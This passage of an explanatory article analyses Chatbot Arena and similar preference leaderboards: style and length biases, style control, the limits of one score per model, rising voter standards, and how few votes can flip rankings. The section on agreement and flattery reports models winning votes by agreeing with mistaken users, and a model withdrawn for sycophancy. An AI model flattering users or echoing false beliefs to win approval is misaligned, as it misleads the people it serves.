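On Arena, for example, one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs, and it won 62% of those pairs. Kappa is therefore 0.24, and the strength is 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.17. This means that, leaving aside ties, the more structured answer won in 44% of all pairs and lost in 27%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

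If the ranking ignored relevance, rare traits would dominate the list. Being more offensive has the highest kappa of any trait on Arena. The more offensive answer won 87% of the time, but the judge saw a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, so the trait's strength is about 0.005.

The table gives the strength of several traits, with the percentage of differing pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won.

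| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.07 (76%) | 0.13 (76%) |
| More examples | 0.10 (62%) | 0.22 (75%) | 0.11 (70%) |
| More confident | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
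| Refuses to answer | −0.05 (13%) | 0.01 (59%) | −0.05 (34%) |

When the judge considered one Arena answer more accurate than the other, that answer won about two thirds of the time, a higher rate than for length or formatting. Accuracy has a lower strength because the judge saw a difference in accuracy in only 30% of pairs, while 96% differed in verbosity. Voters seem to respond to accuracy, but they often choose between answers that the judge considered equally accurate, and then other qualities must determine the vote.

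The accuracy figures are also the least reliable in the table. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs themselves to test the judge. When both they and the judge found a difference, they picked the same answer 95% of the time on verbosity, but only 64% of the time on factual correctness. Random mistakes by the judge would make the effect of accuracy look smaller than it is. But the judge tended to rate longer, better-structured and more confident answers as more correct. If voters make the same mistake, the figures exaggerate how well voters detect errors.

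### Length and formatting in the three datasets

People preferred longer answers in all three datasets, but the preference was weakest on Arena. Some Arena voters may have wanted quick answers to the questions they had asked, though PRISM participants also rated answers to their own questions and verbosity mattered more to them. PRISM's answers were short, so a longer one may have added something useful. The datasets also differ in their models and prompts, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone.

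Formatting has low strength in PRISM mostly because it rarely varied. The two answers differed in structure in only 20% of pairs, probably because the models had been asked for 50 words or fewer. When they did differ, the more structured answer won 73% of the time, a higher rate than on Arena.

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same answers, so the two groups can be compared more closely. Findeis and colleagues split each group's verdicts into two sets and got nearly identical results.

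| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts chose the longer answer in roughly 66% of pairs and non-experts in 69%, a small difference. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb, and GPT-4 Turbo even more so. If so, replacing the crowd with experts would reduce the advantage of long answers but not remove it.

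All of these figures are correlations. Longer answers tend to have more examples and headings, and often more correct information, so a voter who cared only about the information would still appear to prefer longer answers. No single trait predicts votes well, either. For example, always choosing the longer Arena answer would predict the winner 58% of the time.

### Taking length and formatting out of the score

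In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's developers tried to separate these effects from the models' scores. Many users had wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of the text to the Bradley-Terry formula: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

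For each feature, the method calculates the difference between the two answers as a share of their total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The formula gives 0.02 when two answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40, because 20 extra tokens are a much larger share of a short answer. The method then rescales the four features so that a value of 1 means a difference of about one standard deviation, a typical gap for that feature.

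If z₁ to z₄ are the resulting values, the probability that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, s_A and s_B are the models' scores. Each γ measures how much a feature helps an answer win, whichever model wrote it. Maximum likelihood finds the four γ values together with the scores.

This works only because the difference in length varies from battle to battle. If model A's answers were always exactly twice as long as everyone else's, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked A or liked long answers. But A sometimes writes the shorter answer, and if it wins less often in those battles, the fit attributes part of its success to length.

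| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Formatting only | n/a | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the Arena scale, so if two equally strong models wrote answers that differed in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer would get about 56% of the votes. A difference of one standard deviation in the number of lists was worth only about five points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because longer answers usually contain more lists and the regression attributed some of the effect of length to them.

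Some models moved a long way in the ranking, which still allowed shared ranks at the time.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

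The top model, a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, stayed first in every version of the ranking. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The two small models evidently owed much of their position to long, heavily formatted answers.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length affects votes more. How much a control changes a model's standing also depends on how unusual the model's style is, and Opus probably used less formatting than its rivals.

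Style control is now the default for text, but Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it, so readers can see how much it affects a particular model. When Arena launched its search leaderboard in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and made the scores without style control the default while it studied why.

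### Tone and emojis

Heading and word counts leave out much of what people would call style. In April 2025 Arena tested a version of style control that also included each answer's emoji count and tone. An LLM sorted answers into five groups, from "very negative" to "very positive", based on how the model expressed itself rather than whether the subject was cheerful.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, so a calm, factual reply was at a disadvantage on average. With the extra controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

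Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes. Arena attributes this to visitors who ask a model to insult or make fun of them, and then prefer the one that does it properly. This may also be why the more offensive answer usually won in the Arena battles that Findeis and colleagues examined, but usually lost in MultiPref. When users request a particular tone, a correction for tone may penalize a model for following instructions.

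### When style is part of the quality

The same objection applies to length and formatting. A table can make a comparison easier to read, and numbered steps help someone following a recipe. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may also be better. For example, a model that works through a mathematics problem step by step writes more and is more likely to get the right result. Style control would then attribute some of this benefit to length and remove it from the model's score.

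The correction can also remove too little. It applies one average value for length to every request and every voter, although the MultiPref annotators often disagreed about how long an answer should be. Anything it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone, still affects the score.

Arena has since argued that rewarding style is not a mistake, because a chat model has to communicate well. It is more concerned that polished answers will hide errors, and it thinks the best response is to check for errors directly. This is a good argument for the fact-checking ranking, but style control is still useful because fact-checking can't show whether extra headings helped the reader or only made an answer look thorough.

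An experiment could separate the effects of style and substance more cleanly by randomly showing people either a plain or a formatted version of the same answer. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Until such results are available, the corrected scores are best read as estimates of how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, not as measures of substance alone.

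The uncorrected leaderboard scores are relevant to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes, because that person will get its usual style along with its answers. A developer who plans to specify the length and format of a model's answers has more reason to use the corrected scores.

### Agreement and flattery

A model can also win votes by agreeing with the voter. Arena seems especially open to this because the voter is usually the person the model is talking to. Findeis and colleagues included several such traits. The table shows how often the answer with more of each trait won when the two answers differed on it.

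| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with the user | 66% | 52% | 56% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 65% | 32% | 46% |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 68% | 50% | 57% |
| Compliments the user's question or prompt | 57% | 74% | 58% |

On Arena, the more agreeable answer won about two thirds of the time, even when the judge thought the user was wrong. MultiPref's annotators, who rated replies to other people's prompts, usually voted against answers that agreed with a mistaken user. PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages, as Arena's users do, but showed only a slight preference for agreement. This casts some doubt on the idea that Arena and MultiPref differ because people like being told they are right and are stricter about flattery aimed at someone else.

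Another possible explanation is that the judge treated complying with a request as agreeing with the user. Refusals won only 13% of the time among Arena's voters, while MultiPref's annotators often preferred them, probably because some MultiPref prompts ask for harmful content. The study also didn't compare the judge's labels for these four traits with human labels, so the judge may label mistaken agreement differently than a person would.

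Flattery had little effect on Arena votes as a whole, because the two answers rarely differed in how much they flattered the user. The judge detected a difference in agreement in 11% of pairs and in mistaken agreement in 5%. Their strengths were 0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.16 for verbosity. A model that agreed with its users slightly more often would therefore gain few votes.

A small bias in votes can still have a larger effect in training, where a developer rewards the same preference repeatedly. For example, the models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM ratings became more flattering. Developers also have reasons to resist this. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

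Compliments have since become less common in some models. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to several generations of models and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user much more often than GPT-4o did (strength 0.55), but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so about as often as GPT-4o (−0.03).

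## Where one fixed score per model misdescribes the votes

Style control changes the scores on Arena's leaderboard, but each model still has only one score, which has to describe it against every opponent and for every voter. The score also has to hold over time because, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out, Arena's current method assumes that models don't change and weights old and new votes equally.

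### What a single score implies

When each model has one score, odds multiply along a chain of models. If the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, they are 2.25 to 1 for A over C. The odds around any loop of models therefore multiply to 1. Here, the odds for C over A are 1 / 2.25, and 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 / 2.25) = 1. If real votes give a different product, no set of single scores can reproduce them.

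The product rule follows from a broader principle that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If a diner is twice as likely to order soup as salad, adding pasta to the menu may reduce the chance of both, but soup should remain twice as likely as salad.

The product rule follows from the axiom. When someone chooses among A, B and C at once, the ratio of A's chance to B's, times the ratio of B's chance to C's, equals the ratio of A's chance to C's, because B's chance cancels. Under the axiom, each ratio stays the same when the person sees only the two options it compares, so the odds from separate pairs must multiply in the same way.

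*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019), by Kruis, Maris and colleagues, quotes a counterexample to the axiom that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. A listener can choose between a recording of Debussy's string quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. Debussy therefore has a strength of 3 and each Beethoven a strength of 2, so with all three available the axiom gives Debussy a probability of only 3/7, or 43%. It is more natural to expect Debussy to keep its 60% and the two Beethovens to share the rest, since a second recording of the same symphony is no reason to stop wanting Debussy. Kruis and colleagues note that later experiments supported this intuition.

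Debreu's three pairwise probabilities obey the product rule, but they might not if one conductor were slightly better. Listeners comparing the two Beethovens might then choose the better one 90% of the time, since nothing else distinguishes them. Against Debussy the conductor would hardly matter, because most people would choose by composer. Debussy might get 60% against the better Beethoven and 61% against the worse. If each recording had one fixed score, those two results would imply that the better Beethoven beats the worse one only 51% of the time, not 90%.

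### Votes between related models

Chat models also come in near-copies. Developers release new versions of a model, and sell the same generation in several sizes. Bakshi and colleagues, in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether votes between such models break the product rule in the same way. They used the log of 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled every pair of models as related or unrelated, and sorted the related ones by how close the relationship was. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

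P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s_i − s_j)))

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models, which gives the usual formula. If k is above 1 for some kind of pair, votes between those models are more one-sided than the usual formula predicts from their scores. Maximum likelihood estimates the scores and the multipliers together.

| Relationship | Example | Pairs | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k, 2025 votes |
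|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one developer | Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

The number of pairs is for the 2023–24 votes. A multiplier of 1.37 has the same effect as increasing the score gap by 37%. It raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

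Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. With ties left out, these rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points on the Arena scale.

The likely reason is that related models share many of their strengths and weaknesses. A voter's impression of an answer depends partly on the model's general quality and partly on how well its habits suit that voter and that request. Someone who dislikes Llama's tone will mark down both Llama models, so the tone cancels when they meet and the remaining differences decide the vote. If ρ is the correlation between these more variable parts of the two impressions, and unrelated models have a correlation of zero, the multiplier is approximately

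k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Related models write alike. In the 2025 data, family labels added little to how well the similarity of two models' wording predicted how one-sided their votes were. In the 2024 data the labels still added information, so similar wording may not be the whole explanation.

The way Arena samples battles could have produced the pattern instead. The platform shows a new model more often after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, so related models may meet when the voters are unusual. Bakshi and colleagues checked this by giving each model a separate score for every week, and the multipliers hardly changed. Unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching at about the same time does not make votes more one-sided. Adjusting for the mix of prompts also made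 little difference.

The treatment of ties matters more. The multipliers in the table leave out votes without a winner, which are more common between related models (44% for versions and 43% for sizes) than between unrelated ones (35%). People seem either to find two near-copies equally good or bad, or to agree fairly well on which is better. When the researchers counted every tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, because the extra ties move the results closer to even and hide much of the effect.

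The newer data, about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, also give weaker support. Taken together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain, but none is above 1 by a comfortable margin, and they no longer rise steadily as the relationship gets closer. The 2025 results are compatible with the earlier ones but include too few votes to show that the effect is equally strong. MultiPref could be a cleaner test because its designers paired the models at random. Its multiplier for sizes was 1.47, but this came from a single pair of models, and the interval ran from 0.83 to 2.37.

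*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also found that Arena votes contain loops that no single score per model can represent. Xing attributes this to people paying more attention to some comparisons than to others, so an even split may mean either that two answers are equally good or that voters did not look closely. Bakshi and colleagues object that inattention should make votes between near-copies less one-sided, since those answers are the hardest to tell apart, but they found the opposite.

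### What this changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for family relationships barely changes the order of the models. In the 2023–24 data, the average model moved by 2.2 points, no model moved by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so the related pairs have little influence on the ranking. In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers.

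On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had kept out of the fit, ordinary scores made the odds between related models about 9% too close to even on the logarithmic scale, and the correction roughly halved the error. The error is small when two models are nearly level, but it affects the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one.

Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues used their fitted multipliers to simulate direct votes and indirect votes, in which the new version faced unrelated models. With 1,000 decisive votes, the estimated win rate was typically off by 1.5 percentage points using direct votes and 3.0 points using indirect votes. With 3,000 votes, the errors were 0.9 and 2.7 points. More indirect votes reduce the random error but cannot remove the bias from using the wrong formula.

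Arena's votes test only the product rule, because its users see two answers at a time. To test Luce's axiom, the researchers had four LLM judges choose among three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts. One of the three was either a near-copy of another answer or an answer of similar strength from an unrelated model. The odds of the remaining model beating the original were about 10% higher with the near-copy than with the unrelated answer, so the near-copy took its votes mostly from the original.

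Part of this effect may come from combining different prompts. If two related models are both good at code and both bad at poetry, they will tend to win on the same prompts and so take wins from each other, even if every individual choice obeys the axiom. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average increase was about 3% and could have been zero, although two judges showed a clear effect. In PRISM, where participants also saw up to four answers at once, the effect was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

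### Voters who want different things

The product rule can fail even if every voter is consistent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them from F to A. In the second, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking, but everyone's favorite is A, B or C, and everyone ranks F fourth.

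In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet gets 60% of the votes in every pairing. This breaks the product rule, which would give A 69% against C. A gets only 60% because the same people are in the majority each time.

The Bradley-Terry model gives both populations the same ranking, from A to F. Suppose everyone tries the top three models. In the first population, 40% of people try the three models they like least and miss their favorite, F. In the second, everyone's favorite is among the three. Because the two populations produce identical pairwise results, telling them apart would require several comparisons from each voter.

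Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard for such lists called local stability. A list of the top k models meets it if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. For a list of three, the limit is a third. In the first population, the list A, B, C fails because 40% of people prefer F to all three. The list A, B, F passes because both groups have their favorite on it.

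To see whether this could matter on Arena, the researchers built a simulation from the 2025 votes. They took the 20 highest-scoring models and the 20 most common categories of prompt, and calculated a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each category. They created artificial voters, each with preferences close to one of these rankings, and assigned more voters to the more common categories. When voters within a category differed little, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the standard for its top four and its top five. With moderate differences it failed only for the top five, and with large differences it always passed, because no large group of voters still shared an unmet preference.

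The simulation shows that an Arena-style ranking can leave out a sizeable group, but not that Arena's real voters are divided this way. It treats prompt categories as groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, but someone who asks for both code and poems belongs to two of these groups. For that person, separate leaderboards for code and writing would solve the problem without changing how Arena combines votes.

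The researchers also designed a ranking method that adds models for people poorly served by those already on the list. In the simulation, it passed the test at every list length, a much better result than its mathematical guarantee. For a list of k models, the guarantee allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer some model left off it. For a list of five, that fraction is greater than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The method also has to choose each voter's next comparison based on their earlier ones. In sample runs, half the simulated voters made at least 5 comparisons under one version of the method and at least 24 under the other. Early Arena users averaged fewer than three conversations each, so the platform would have to ask much more of them.

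In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 of the real 2025 votes by language and found that models' ranks changed considerably between language families. The overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of those five, ranked last of 52 models in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

Language probably matters, because models differ in how well they write each one, and rankings separated the models more when votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped at random. But several of the study's figures make the divisions look deeper than the evidence shows. The researchers report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out (their abstract says nearly two thirds), meaning that each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. The same 72% would cancel if every pair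 of models split its votes 64 to 36, which could happen even if all the voters had the same tastes and the models did better on different prompts.

Small groups can also produce extreme rankings by chance, and Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, about one for each model. They report that a set of five rankings fits 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking fits only 21% by the same standard. However, a vote counts as fitted if any one of the five rankings predicts it well. Two opposite rankings could pass that test for nearly every vote, because one of them would always favor the winner. To show that the five rankings describe real groups of voters, the researchers would have to choose the right ranking for each new vote before seeing the result.

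### Voters whose standards rise

People's standards can also change while a model stays the same. The models in Arena's battles improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last.

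Chen and colleagues investigated this using the 1.26 million votes from that period on pairs of models with fixed versions. They compared votes only with other votes on the same pair, using the formula

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own baseline to account for how good the two models are, so β measures how verdicts on the same models changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

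The same voters became harsher over time, so the change was not only a matter of harsher voters replacing more lenient ones. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same identifier on the same pair of models at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this figure comes from only 1,292 identifiers. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Their first recorded vote on a given pair of models was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

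These results suggest that people get used to better AI, whether on Arena or elsewhere, and come to expect more. The change seems to be gradual, since seeing a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Voters might have started asking harder questions, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, for whether a prompt involved code or mathematics, and for the seven signs of difficulty in Arena's log. The share still rose by 1.63 points a month. It rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single exchange, and it also rose in each of the seven most common languages.

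Another possibility is that companies changed how they ran the models, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.41 points a month for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by 2.12 points for models with published weights, which nobody can quietly replace with a different model under the same name. The votes also rose by 1.16 points a month on pairs drawn from eight models whose answers stayed a steady length throughout, which makes changes to their settings less likely.

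The voting page changed 56 times. If a new layout had made the "both are bad" button easier to find, the share of "both are bad" votes should have jumped that day. Chen and colleagues allowed for a separate jump at every change and still found a rise of 1.03 points a month between changes. When they left out the surge of new visitors in August 2024, the main figure fell only to 1.56.

The log doesn't contain the prompts, so the researchers could not rule out changes in them that its labels miss. They estimated that, under their usual assumption, hidden features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the measured features to explain it away. But that assumption allows prompts to explain very little of the variation in votes. If prompts could explain 10% of it, the figure would fall to 2.7. The evidence for stricter voters is good, but the 36-fold estimate makes it look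 stronger than it is.

Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether people demanded better answers or just noticed more flaws. They can't show that better models caused the change either, because the average quality of Arena's models rose at a nearly constant rate over time, as did people's general experience with AI. Some votes attributed to the same person may have come from different people sharing an internet address. The data end in August 2024, and people may have become even stricter since then or stopped changing.

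### Why the ranking held steady

In 2024, when people cast most of these votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes had an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of data, that share probably changed by no more than 1.9 points in either direction. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models, and was four to six points lower in December than in May. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes mainly from 2024.

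Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. A voter sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum standard, r. If both answers fall below r, the voter chooses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the better one. If the answers are worth 6 and 5, a voter with a standard of 4 picks the first, while a voter with a standard of 7 rejects both. Raising the standard can turn a win into a rejection of both answers, but not into a win for the other answer. The voter applies the same standard to both answers, so a change in it largely cancels out, as a grader's leniency does when the same grader marks both.

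The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes could still change. Suppose it wins 60 of 100 battles, and stricter voters would reject both answers in 20 of them. If the stronger model had won 12 of those 20, it would now have 48 wins out of 80, still 60%. If it had won only 5, it would have 55 out of 80, or 69%. The theory doesn't guarantee a steady share, so the flat result in 2024 is informative.

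Rising standards can still affect Arena scores, because the platform counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, the average in 2024, and 64% of all votes are decisive, its lead is about 75 points. If stricter voting reduces the decisive share to 50%, the lead shrinks to 58 points, even though people who pick a winner choose the same model as often as before. The order of the two models stays the same, but the estimated gap between them depends on when the votes were cast.

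The rise in "both are bad" votes also misleads a company that tracks how often people reject its model's answers. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 unchanged models with many votes, and 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs without that model and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Arena could use the same correction to report whether people find today's answers more acceptable than last year's, but it would have to keep some old models in its battles.

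## How few votes, careless or false, can change a ranking

Two models may be so close that a handful of honest votes decides which one leads. Some visitors vote carelessly, and someone who wants a model to rise could cast false votes for it. These three kinds of vote affect a ranking in different ways, and researchers have tested all of them by changing records of past Arena votes and refitting the scores.

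### Removing the votes that matter most

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader in an early public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Testing every pair of votes would require about 1.65 billion new fits, so they estimated each vote's effect separately. Removing a vote changes the scores roughly in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one, as in an Elo update, so an upset has much more influence than an expected result. The researchers removed the votes with the largest estimated effect on the gap between two models, then refitted all the scores to check that the order had changed.

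Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the runner-up lost to a much weaker model. In one battle, a user who wanted to learn how to package Python code preferred an unfinished answer from Vicuna-13B. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects and preferred a list of general AI projects from another small model. GPT-5.1 rated the losing answer clearly better both times. These two votes are little evidence that Arena votes are poor in general, because the method picks out upsets and would find the oddest votes in any dataset.

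Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty.

Such small numbers are possible only when models are practically tied. Suppose a model has won about 75% of 5,000 battles. Removing one loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises its Bradley-Terry score by about

0.9 / (5,000 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.001

or 0.17 points on the Arena scale. Two such votes can reverse a lead of a third of a point, which corresponds to an expected 50.05% of the votes. When Huang and colleagues took the runner-up out of the data altogether, they had to remove 38 votes to unseat the leader. Without the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63, which is still only 0.1% of the total.

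They ran the same test on other sets of comparisons, including basketball results.

| Comparisons | Total | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Arena for questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
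| Arena for search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. The basketball result supports the second explanation, since the winner of a game doesn't depend on anyone's taste or attention.

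### Adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes, and tested it on seven datasets. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Reversing a vote has the largest effect because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Huang and colleagues had changed the leader by removing only two votes, so these searches can miss the smallest set of votes that would work.

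The ranking as a whole was much more stable than first place. After reversing 30 well-chosen votes, the new order of the 64 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.985 with the old one. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair, so only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had changed order. Reversing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Arena regularly retires old models, and if it also dropped their past votes, the remaining models could change rank even if voters' preferences stayed the same.

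### What confidence intervals miss

Arena's confidence intervals already show which models are nearly tied, but they account only for random variation, which largely cancels out. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed the same in 77. Votes chosen for their effect all shift the score in the same direction. The model with 5,000 battles in the example above would have a margin of error of about 11 points, but removing 67 of its worst upsets, 1.3% of its battles, would raise its score by that much.

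Ranks based on confidence intervals can change too, though less easily than ranks based on scores alone. Under Arena's old rule, which allowed shared ranks, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes moved another model into a tie for first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the lower model's whole interval to end up above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as reversing the order of the scores. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, for example, it took 19 removals instead of two.

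### Careless votes

Random votes pull win rates toward 50%, which may be one reason Arena's crowd favored GPT-4-Turbo less strongly than the experts did. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and 90% becomes 86%. The rating leads shrink from 70 points to 63 and from 382 to 315. If the random votes are spread evenly across all pairs, no win rate crosses 50%, so the stronger model in each pair still comes out ahead once there are enough votes.

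Random votes increase the number of votes needed to find out which of two models people prefer. If a share r of votes is random, the gap between two nearly equal models shrinks to 1 − r times its original size, but the scatter of the results stays about the same. The platform then needs 1 / (1 − r)² times as many votes for the same certainty, which is 23% more if 10% of votes are random and about twice as many if 30% are.

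In a simulation with ten items, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found that the ranking stayed close to the best achievable when coin tosses replaced 30% of the results. Arena ranks hundreds of models, many of them nearly tied, so its ranking probably tolerates fewer random votes.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of the public votes in real Arena data with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models.

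| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

At 10%, two of the three models moved five places, but in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%, so these shifts look like chance movements among models with close scores, and another random draw could have moved them differently. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so their scores were already not very precise.

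Nobody knows what share of real Arena votes is careless. Disagreement with other voters doesn't reliably identify careless votes, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of −0.12, slightly worse than chance, to 0.27, depending on the models and the criterion they were judging.

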